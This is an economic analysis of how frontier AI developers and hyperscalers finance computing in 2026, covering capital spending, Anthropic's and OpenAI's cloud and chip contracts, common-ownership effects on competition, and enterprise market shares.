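The hyperscalers paid for most of the early building out of their own earnings, but those earnings no longer cover the cost. Their capital spending rose from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 per cent a year, while their cash from operations was growing only 23 per cent. On those trends, the five companies' capital spending would overtake their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year, but both already had negative free cash flow (capital spending above cash from operations) by October 2026. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about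 $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

Outside investors have made up the difference, and the largest companies do not appear to be short of capital. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder, and FactSet (2026) describes growing use of large leases. All five companies remain profitable, because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. Analysts expect the five to account for 52 per cent of capital spending by S&P 500 companies by 2028, up from 30 per cent in 2025, according to forecasts collected by S&P Global (2026).

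Developers are a harder test because they have short financial histories. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing, much of which investors agreed to before the company's revenue surged in early 2026. In the largest part, a company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection, is repaid after the rest and pays 8.5 per cent.

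Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier computing in the near term. The unprotected loan supports that conclusion, since its lenders accepted a higher interest rate when, according to the theory, they might have refused to lend. But that loan was only 13 per cent of the total. The deal does not show whether investors would have lent Anthropic the whole $34.5 billion at any interest rate without Broadcom's backing, and a start-up with no rich supplier would have to seek loans without such backing.

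Smaller cloud companies report more difficulty raising money. In a panel discussion The Information held with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, participants treated capital as a bigger bottleneck than computing. All three companies need outside money to build, so they would naturally notice its price, but Dylan Patel describes the same obstacle. A small cloud company has to sign up a customer before anyone will lend to it, whereas Meta and SpaceX can build first and decide later whether to use the computing or rent it out. Requiring a signed customer instead of charging a higher interest rate is much what Stiglitz and Weiss would expect lenders to do.

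There is less evidence about small developers. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors will back companies that spend far less than frontier developers. Their combined spending on research computing was less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's planned computing spending for 2026. It is unclear whether they wanted more money and could not get it, or saw no use for it.

The two leading start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI, both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI's was far larger. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion, though its growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term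 computing. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), but its operating loss was $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

Anthropic's quarterly results fit poorly with Amodei's claim that developers profit when they underestimate demand. If Anthropic did underestimate demand, it was able to add computing capacity through short-term contracts, but the cost seems to have used up the extra profit.

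Investors have treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently but have funded both. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on computing, yet by November OpenAI was raising billions at its highest valuation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing and still had $131 billion of it. It listed in an autumn when chip shares lost about a quarter of their value, so falling AI shares did not stop the strongest start-up from listing, though they may have hurt weaker ones more.

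### Dylan Patel's forecast of two firms

Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI computing by the end of 2028, because they can earn more from it than other buyers and can therefore outbid them. His firm sells research on chips and data centres, so a forecast of intense bidding for both is good for its business.

The argument starts from the cost of computing, which is $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. Anyone with the chips can earn a little more than that by running Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and selling its output. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it can pay a chip owner $25 million, more than the owner would make with Kimi, and still profit. SpaceX has behaved as the argument predicts. According to Dylan Patel, it has rented computing to Anthropic and Google for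 $25 million to $40 million per megawatt instead of keeping all of it for Grok.

He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. He estimates that the two labs took about 30 per cent of the 2026 additions and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. To reach 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, they would need 70 to 80 per cent of that year's additions, which he called "a very aggressive goal". He also assumes that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

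The forecast depends mostly on the two labs' share of the computing capacity added in 2028. Suppose the world began 2026 with 50 gigawatts, of which the labs used 4, and each year's new chips do twice as much per watt as the previous year's. The labs would then end 2028 with 61 per cent of the world's computing if they took 75 per cent of that year's additions, but with 42 per cent if they took 45 per cent, as in 2027.

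Epoch AI sees the same trend, but at a slower pace. It puts the two labs at 15 to 20 per cent of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they began at 20 per cent and grew a third faster than the world total, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 per cent around the end of 2030. Newer figures are also consistent with a rising share. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the two labs' spending grows three and four times.

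Outbidding everybody also raises the price. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a chip had already risen by about 30 per cent that year. How much more the labs can afford depends on how they use their computing. Dylan Patel's breakdown has about 40 per cent serving customers and the rest going to research and training. If the $50 million in revenue per megawatt refers only to the computing that serves customers, as his example suggests, the average across everything the lab rents is $20 million. Anthropic's third quarter is consistent with this, since it took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing. A lab in this position could profitably pay $40 million for an extra megawatt used only to serve customers, but it would lose money if all its computing cost more than $20 million per megawatt.

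Dylan Patel thinks most computing will still sell for less than that at the end of 2027, because builders usually have to sign a customer before they can borrow. He also expects Nvidia and the makers of memory chips to raise their prices as they see what the labs can pay. In that case, two labs could hold most of the computing while their suppliers collected much of the profit. A forecast of few firms would then be correct, but those firms would not earn what Amodei expects.

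Withheld models are another obstacle, which he raised himself. OpenAI had held back a version of its Astra model, and Anthropic was keeping its best model to itself. When leading labs sell something less than their best, competitors catch up with the models customers can buy, and the labs' revenue per megawatt stops rising, which weakens their bids. This would matter less if the withheld models sped up the labs' own research enough to make up for the lost sales.

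The argument is weakest in its treatment of Google. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and DeepMind may have used as much of it as OpenAI had in total. Dylan Patel names Meta and SpaceX as "the only plausible #3" because they are hoarding computing, and he wonders whether Google would sell the labs so much of its own. Google does not have to outbid the labs for computing it already owns. It is also one of the two survivors in Pejic's forecast.

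### Cheaper ways to keep up

Buying most of the world's computing power excludes rivals only if they need comparable amounts. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to match a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions. Followers can also start from someone else's open-weight model or use a better model's answers as training data, a technique known as distillation.

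*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* presents scenarios in which the cost of a frontier training run rises to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce, while the cost of reaching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million. The ratio between the two costs would grow from about 40 to several thousand. The paper compares this outcome to the car market, with closed models as the luxury brands and open models doing most of the routine work. The frontier figures assume that someone is willing to pay that much.

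Chinese labs are the best evidence that a follower can manage with less computing capacity. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading ones have 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has much more. He expects Anthropic to have over 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026. Yet the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Patel's explanation is that no lab has yet used all its capacity to train one model. If Mythos needed less than 200 megawatts for its largest training phase, a lab with 200 could in principle train a similar model, provided that it already knew how, which Anthropic uses most of its remaining capacity to work out.

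Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers skip this exploration. If they do, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing than of OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is larger, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three companies and the estimates are so uncertain.

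The advantage of following may also shrink. Dylan Patel expects labs to put a growing share of their computing into training itself as AI takes over more of the research and models keep learning after release. A follower with 200 megawatts would then be unable to copy the largest training runs, even if it knew exactly how they were done. For now, having less money affects how far behind a developer is more than whether it can compete at all. Developers also differ widely in income. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

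### The limits of the economy and the effects of a bust

Frontier spending cannot keep multiplying for long. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Until now the leading labs could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing. Once they have taken most of it, quadrupling their computing every year would require total spending to more than double every year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks spending on that scale is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

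Dylan Patel agrees that money will run short and expects the shortage to show first in interest rates. He guesses that Meta, which has borrowed at 5 to 6 per cent, would willingly pay 8, and that everyone else would then have to pay more. This would be ordinary competition for funds, not yet rationing, but the companies priced out would be those with the least to offer a lender.

The forecasts Vanguard compiled have hyperscaler spending levelling off much sooner, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Computing capacity would still grow, because new chips add to the old ones and do more for the same money. But if training budgets also levelled off, a growing market would have room for more firms. The forecast of a few lasting developers therefore depends on training costs continuing to grow. The economy can support that growth for only a few more years, and by then the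 developers would need another way to keep newcomers out.

A sudden fall in spending could have the opposite effect, if Wheeler is right that the dominant firms would absorb their rivals. This is plausible because nervous lenders ration capital, favouring borrowers with cash, collateral or a guarantor, and Google and Anthropic have all three. A company that loses $10.9 billion in a quarter depends on investors who could change their minds. Even the largest firms would face some risk, because Broadcom has guaranteed some of Anthropic's payments, and Google has guaranteed some of the rent owed by Fluidstack, which leases data centres for Anthropic's use. Either might have to pay just when its own sales were falling.

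A bust would also make computing cheap. Owners of half-empty data centres might rent to a newcomer for less than the $10 million per megawatt it costs today, which would lower the barrier that protects the leaders. Wheeler's outcome is more likely if lenders are still turning newcomers away when prices reach their lowest point, unless computing stays cheap until those lenders return.

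## Contracts between AI developers and cloud companies

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both buying computing from several large cloud companies, and Amazon and Microsoft each owned shares in both developers. In the forecast, by contrast, each developer relies on one large cloud company, as OpenAI once relied on Microsoft. The terms of the computing contracts determine who loses money if demand falls short, and so which companies could survive a bad year.

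### How the money circulates

In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the developer, and the developer promises to buy the cloud company's computing capacity. The cloud company also sells the developer's models to its own customers through an online marketplace and keeps part of the revenue.

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $10 billion a year on computing. Providing that capacity costs the cloud company $7 billion a year. As in Amodei's example, $10 billion of computing supports $15 billion of sales. Half of the sales go through the marketplace, where the cloud company keeps 20 per cent. The table compares this case with a year in which sales reach only $3 billion.

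| Billions of dollars | Sales as planned | Sales far below plan |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' payments | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Cloud company's commission | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Developer's computing bill | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Developer's profit or loss | 3.5 | −7.3 |
| Developer's cash at the end of the year | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Cloud company's profit | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on computing capacity from that company. If the capacity costs $7 billion to provide, the cloud company in effect pays $7 billion for its shares while reporting $10 billion of sales. Investors worry about such circular deals because a cloud company's growth may come from its own money rather than from people who use AI.

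When the developer's sales fall by $12 billion, the developer loses $10.8 billion and the cloud company only $1.2 billion, because the developer still has to pay for the capacity. The cloud company also loses through its shares in the developer. If it owned 12 per cent, it would bear another $1.3 billion of the developer's loss, and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $9.5 billion.

A minimum payment protects the cloud company only while the developer can pay it, and in a second bad year the developer could not pay in full. It would start that year with $2.7 billion, earn another $2.7 billion and owe $10 billion. The cloud company could collect at most $5.4 billion, plus its commission, for capacity that costs it $7 billion.

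Cloud companies have invested much less in AI developers than the developers have committed to spend with them. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), but Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Even if Amazon invests all of the further $15 billion it has offered, its money will cover less than a third of that spending. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

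### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to publish the main terms of its contracts before it could sell shares to the public. The table draws on *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), two accounts of the prospectus and its first amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
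|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity that it fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

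Anthropic's three hyperscaler contracts commit it to spending at least $276.2 billion, even if it needs less computing than it expected. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Rijo notes that Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the original filing, so it grew by almost $7 billion in a week.

The SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic could pay far less. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for at most seven months from December, or less than $22 billion.

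SpaceX, which also competes with Anthropic, can cancel on the same terms and take the capacity back at three months' notice. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of SpaceX's prospectus about using the same data centres for its own model, Grok. SpaceX would lose a lot of income by cancelling, though. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that a year of Anthropic's payments equals 63 per cent of SpaceX's revenue.

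Anthropic can afford its bills for the next year. About $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and it had nearly twice that in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean. The later years are riskier because Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending. Many can use less or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, they had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers about 26 times that amount.

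### Why the totals differ

Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $542 billion to $895 billion. The reports count different kinds of contract, and Anthropic signed more contracts between its first and second filings. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) gives a total within that range, based on the investor site's own ledger.

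| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from those three, SpaceX (at its maximum) and smaller companies such as Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of computing from various providers, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
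| $671.5 billion | Signed contracts at face value, including maximum amounts | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | The $475 billion, plus leases of computing chips | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment | Rijo |

Mowshowitz read the October version closely and put the total at roughly $800 billion. Even the largest figure may understate what Anthropic plans to spend, because Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations. Adding that estimate to $895.4 billion would take the total past $1 trillion.

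The largest figure for Anthropic's contracts greatly overstates what the company must pay whatever happens. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of the contracts as non-cancellable and says that Anthropic could cancel part of another $218 billion. The non-cancellable amount is the best guide to the risk, although it includes contracts that Anthropic could leave if a supplier failed to meet its obligations.

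### Suppliers that own shares and lend money

Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement from March 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 if it meets conditions in some of its computing contracts and reaches certain revenue targets. Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses the targets. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the amount that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion. The published contracts don't disclose the targets. With either figure, Google's money is most likely to arrive late when sales are weak, which is also when Anthropic would need it most.

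Amazon's further $15 billion depends instead on computing capacity and becomes available in steps of $5 billion. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, Amazon can deduct the money from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, so it would not have to wait for a struggling Anthropic to pay.

Broadcom takes more risk because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, rising to 13 per cent during a breach, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic ran out of money, Broadcom could lose the rent and would also have to honour its guarantee on Anthropic's other chip leases.

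These suppliers have little formal control. Anthropic limits Amazon to 12 per cent of its shares and Google to 14.99 per cent, although either company can waive its own limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of non-voting shares held mostly by strategic business partners.

The limit on Amazon does not cap what it can gain or lose, because the loans rise in value with the shares. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion in loans. At Amazon's prices per share, the whole position is equivalent to about 3.5 billion shares. Anthropic's last private valuation, $965 billion (Fortune, 2026), implies about 16.4 billion shares in total. Amazon therefore has a financial interest in roughly a fifth of Anthropic, worth more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

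Anthropic also depends on hyperscalers to reach customers. Their marketplaces accounted for 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Hyperscalers could hurt Anthropic's sales without reducing its computing supply, for instance by promoting their own models more heavily in their marketplaces.

Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might put their own computing needs first and might learn enough about its business to compete better against it. Its response is a programme called Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as essentially setting up its own data centres. Outside partners will find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, over five years. The programme would make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors,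 but the rent is another bill it must pay even if demand falls.

### OpenAI's move away from Microsoft

OpenAI came much closer to having a single backer, Microsoft. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Under OpenAI's published terms, products it developed with others for use inside customers' software had to run only on Azure. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of experts verified that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

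The two companies loosened these ties six months later. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out the new terms:

- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud.
- Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, but no longer exclusively.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress it makes towards AGI.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology but kept its 27 per cent stake and remains OpenAI's main cloud supplier, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the change. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in a memo that the partnership limited its reach among business customers, index.vn reports.

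By then OpenAI had turned to Amazon as well. In February 2026, when Amazon pledged to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to their existing $38 billion cloud contract. Amazon had completed its investment by the end of July and held about 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

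OpenAI's largest contract is with Oracle, not with its shareholders Microsoft or Amazon. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI has promised $730.4 billion in all, of which about $300 billion (41 per cent) is for Oracle, 34 per cent for Microsoft and 19 per cent for Amazon. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and most of these contracts have no public cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the total is mostly a minimum, like Anthropic's promise to Amazon, or mostly a maximum, like Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

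Chip makers have made different kinds of deals. In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of chips and gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns that right in stages as it installs chips and AMD's share price rises, so a rise in AMD's stock would help OpenAI pay for the chips. A month earlier, Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. A letter of intent is not a binding contract, and press totals that count it as one overstate what each side owes. Broadcom agreed to build ten gigawatts of chips to OpenAI's design.

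In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft still received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so it must have relied on investors' money to pay its other suppliers and its staff. The weak-sales column of the table shows the same situation on a much smaller scale.

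### Developers inside a larger company

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't have to satisfy an outside backer, because the parent company pays for the models and owns much of the computing capacity. If Gemini sells poorly, Alphabet's shareholders bear the whole loss through lower profits, but no supplier can withhold the next $5 billion if Google DeepMind misses a target.

A parent company can also put spare computing capacity to other uses. Google can rent it to cloud customers and Meta can use it to choose advertisements, while SpaceX has rented much of its own to Anthropic. But a parent can close or shrink its AI laboratory when it has better uses for the money. Anthropic's contracts oblige it to keep paying for computing until 2036, whereas Meta's directors could cut the budget for Muse next year. A developer inside a larger company is therefore less likely than an independent one to run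 out of money, but more likely to stop developing frontier models by choice.

Even these companies depend on others. AIStockWire's ledger includes $65.2 billion of computing that Meta has contracted to buy from other companies. Google, which has its own chips, comes closest to being self-sufficient.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It legally required the five companies to provide information. In January 2025 its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*.

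The staff found that the cloud companies received shares in the developers and, in some cases, part of their revenue. Some also obtained exclusive rights or a say in certain decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, often at a discount. The staff warned that such partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a developer to change clouds, and give a cloud company technical and business information that its competitors lacked. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

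Some of this is out of date. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, and Anthropic runs its models on four makers' chips, using software that took it years to build. But switching clouds now has another cost, because a developer that moved its work would still owe the minimum payments. The concern about information looks as serious as it did in 2025, since Anthropic itself raised it with investors.

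### Why a part-owner might compete less hard

A hyperscaler that owns part of a rival gets some of its lost profits back when customers switch to that rival. In 1986 the economists Robert Reynolds and Bruce Snapp worked out the effect in the Cournot model. Suppose that there are two firms and that one owns a share s of the other without controlling it. The owner then chooses how much to sell by adding s times the rival's profit to its own. The margin between price and unit cost rises from (a − c)/3 to

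P − c = (a − c)/(3 − s).

If the owner's stake in its rival, s, is one fifth, like Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic, the margin rises by 7 per cent. The owner sells about 14 per cent less than it would without the stake, and the rival sells 7 per cent more. Both firms stay in the market, but prices are higher and the rival has a larger share.

Hyperscalers can earn more from supplying rival AI developers than from owning shares in them. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 for Amazon's own model, which costs $40 to run, leaving Amazon $60. If the customer switches to Claude through Amazon's marketplace, Amazon might keep $20 as commission. If Anthropic spends $40 of the rest on computing from Amazon, at a 30 per cent margin, Amazon earns another $12. Anthropic keeps the remaining $40, and if Amazon owns one-fifth of Anthropic, its part of that is $8. Amazon therefore recovers $40 of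 the $60, with $32 coming from commission and computing and $8 from its shares.

There is little direct evidence that any of this has weakened competition in AI. The clearest sign is in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that their earlier agreement had restricted it. Microsoft still accepted limits on how much computing it could use to develop AGI from OpenAI's technology before the panel verified that AGI had been reached. These restrictions came from the contract, not from Microsoft's shares in OpenAI, but Microsoft might not have accepted them from a company it did not partly own.

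A cloud company can own part of a developer and rent computing to it while still competing with it at the frontier, as Google does with Anthropic. Amazon sells its own models but is not among the leading developers. That could be because it gains enough from Anthropic and OpenAI, or because its researchers have fallen behind, and the contracts don't show which.

Research on other industries doesn't settle the matter. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), estimated that ticket prices were 3 to 7 per cent higher because the same investment funds owned shares in several US airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and did not find that common ownership had raised prices. Investment funds also differ from hyperscalers, which own shares in firms that are both their customers and their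 rivals.

### One patron or a shared web

The contracts show that AI developers share suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft each own stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI and sell computing to both. Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic with computing while competing with it. It is still mostly true that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on hyperscalers, but neither belongs to a single one.

If each developer had one backer and each backer funded only one developer, there could be no more developers than rich companies willing to fund one. A developer would probably fail if its backer lost interest, but the backer would have a strong reason to keep paying because it would have no other stake in the market. Such pairs could last a long time.

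In a web of contracts, a developer can survive the loss of any one supplier. Google's contract minimum, for example, is only 14 per cent of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total. This helps Anthropic and OpenAI to last, but their suppliers have less reason to rescue them. If customers moved from Claude to ChatGPT, Amazon would lose on its Anthropic shares but gain on its OpenAI shares, and it could sell computing to OpenAI instead. Because the hyperscalers have a stake in whichever developer wins, the number of developers could fall without harming the hyperscalers much. For the same reason, they can back a promising newcomer, unless the capacity it needs is already committed to someone else under a contract that runs into the 2030s.

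A fall in demand for AI as a whole would be harder for a web of contracts to absorb, because it would affect every supplier at once. The same two developers account for 89 per cent of the $1.57 trillion of contracts in AIStockWire's ledger. They have promised $248 billion to Amazon, whose cloud division had about $578 billion of unfilled orders in September 2026.

The smaller suppliers would probably fail first. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's payments equals 1.5 per cent of Amazon's revenue and 4.1 per cent of Alphabet's, but 39 per cent of the revenue of Akamai, a smaller cloud company, and about 23 times Nscale's. If the smaller suppliers failed, the hyperscalers could buy their data centres cheaply, and the surviving developers would depend more heavily on the few large cloud companies that remained.

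## Market data on shares, prices and new entrants

In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had most of the customers for AI models on almost every available measure, which supports the claim that frontier developers will be few. But the three have traded the lead among themselves, and this counts against the claim that the same companies will stay. The price of a model of any given quality has also fallen steeply, though that threatens the claim about profits only if prices for the best models also fall.

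### Developers on the price-quality frontier

The OECD's July 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, has the broadest count of developers. The number offering language models for work such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of text models on sale rose from 22 to 453. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because it also considers which models are worth buying.

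The OECD scores each model's quality with a weighted index of standard tests, using data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and records the model's price per token (a word or part of a word) when used through the cloud. Each month, it keeps only the cheapest model available at each level of quality, and it calls this group the AI Economic Frontier. Two developers had models on the frontier three years ago. Eight do now, including both technology giants and specialised newcomers from the United States and China, though a place on it lasts only a few months.

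The OECD's frontier differs from the one in Amodei's forecast because a developer can reach it with a mediocre model that is very cheap. Suppose one company sells a model scoring 70 for $10, another sells one scoring 50 for $1, and a third sells one scoring 30 for 10 cents. All three are on the OECD's frontier, but only the first is a frontier developer in the usual sense. If a fourth company offers a score of 50 for 90 cents, the second company drops off, even though the most capable model is still the same. Eight developers can therefore be on this frontier when only three or four are at the limit of capability.

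*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most newcomers had entered below the top of the market. The paper studied Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. (Fradkin also works for Amazon, and two of the other three authors work for Microsoft.) The number of companies with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. By December, 75 of them made open-weight models. The other 10 made closed models, which nobody can run without the developer's permission, and that number had not changed since April.

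Shaked and Sutton's theory allows for a market in which a few firms earn a margin on higher quality while any number of others sell lower-quality products at cost. The number of closed developers stayed at ten over eight months, which supports the claim that entry is rare, although that is a short period and not all ten were at the frontier.

### Enterprise spending and revenue

Two venture capital firms publish estimates of what large companies spend on models, and each ranks one of its own investments first. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the enterprise market at 40 per cent at the end of 2025, OpenAI's at 27 per cent and Google's at 21 per cent, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500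 million and put OpenAI's share at about 56 per cent. The executives expected OpenAI to take 53 per cent in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, The Decoder reported.

The results differ on which firm leads, but the top three's combined share is almost the same, at 88 per cent in Menlo's figures and 89 per cent in the executives' forecast. The results may differ partly because of which customers were included. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) stressed that Anthropic had gained ground even without counting AI coding start-ups, which include some of Anthropic's biggest buyers.

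Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, can see from payment records which AI developers its customers pay, so it doesn't have to survey them. In April 2026, 34.4 per cent of its customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). By August, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. But as The Decoder (2026) points out, Ramp's index counts companies, not dollars, and most of Ramp's customers are American. A firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends millions, and a firm that pays both developers counts for both.

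Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, and OpenAI's at about $24 billion in March, but by the third quarter Anthropic was well ahead. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, warns that developers seem to count sales through cloud companies differently. One may record everything the customer pays, while another records only what remains after the cloud company's cut.

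The difference is probably too small to change the order. If Anthropic records the full price, 48 per cent of its sales still go through cloud marketplaces, and the marketplaces keep a fifth, its third-quarter revenue on the stricter basis would fall from $17 billion to about $15.4 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The comparison leaves out Google, whose Gemini income is hard to separate from that of search, office software and cloud services.

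### Concentration in chatbot traffic

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

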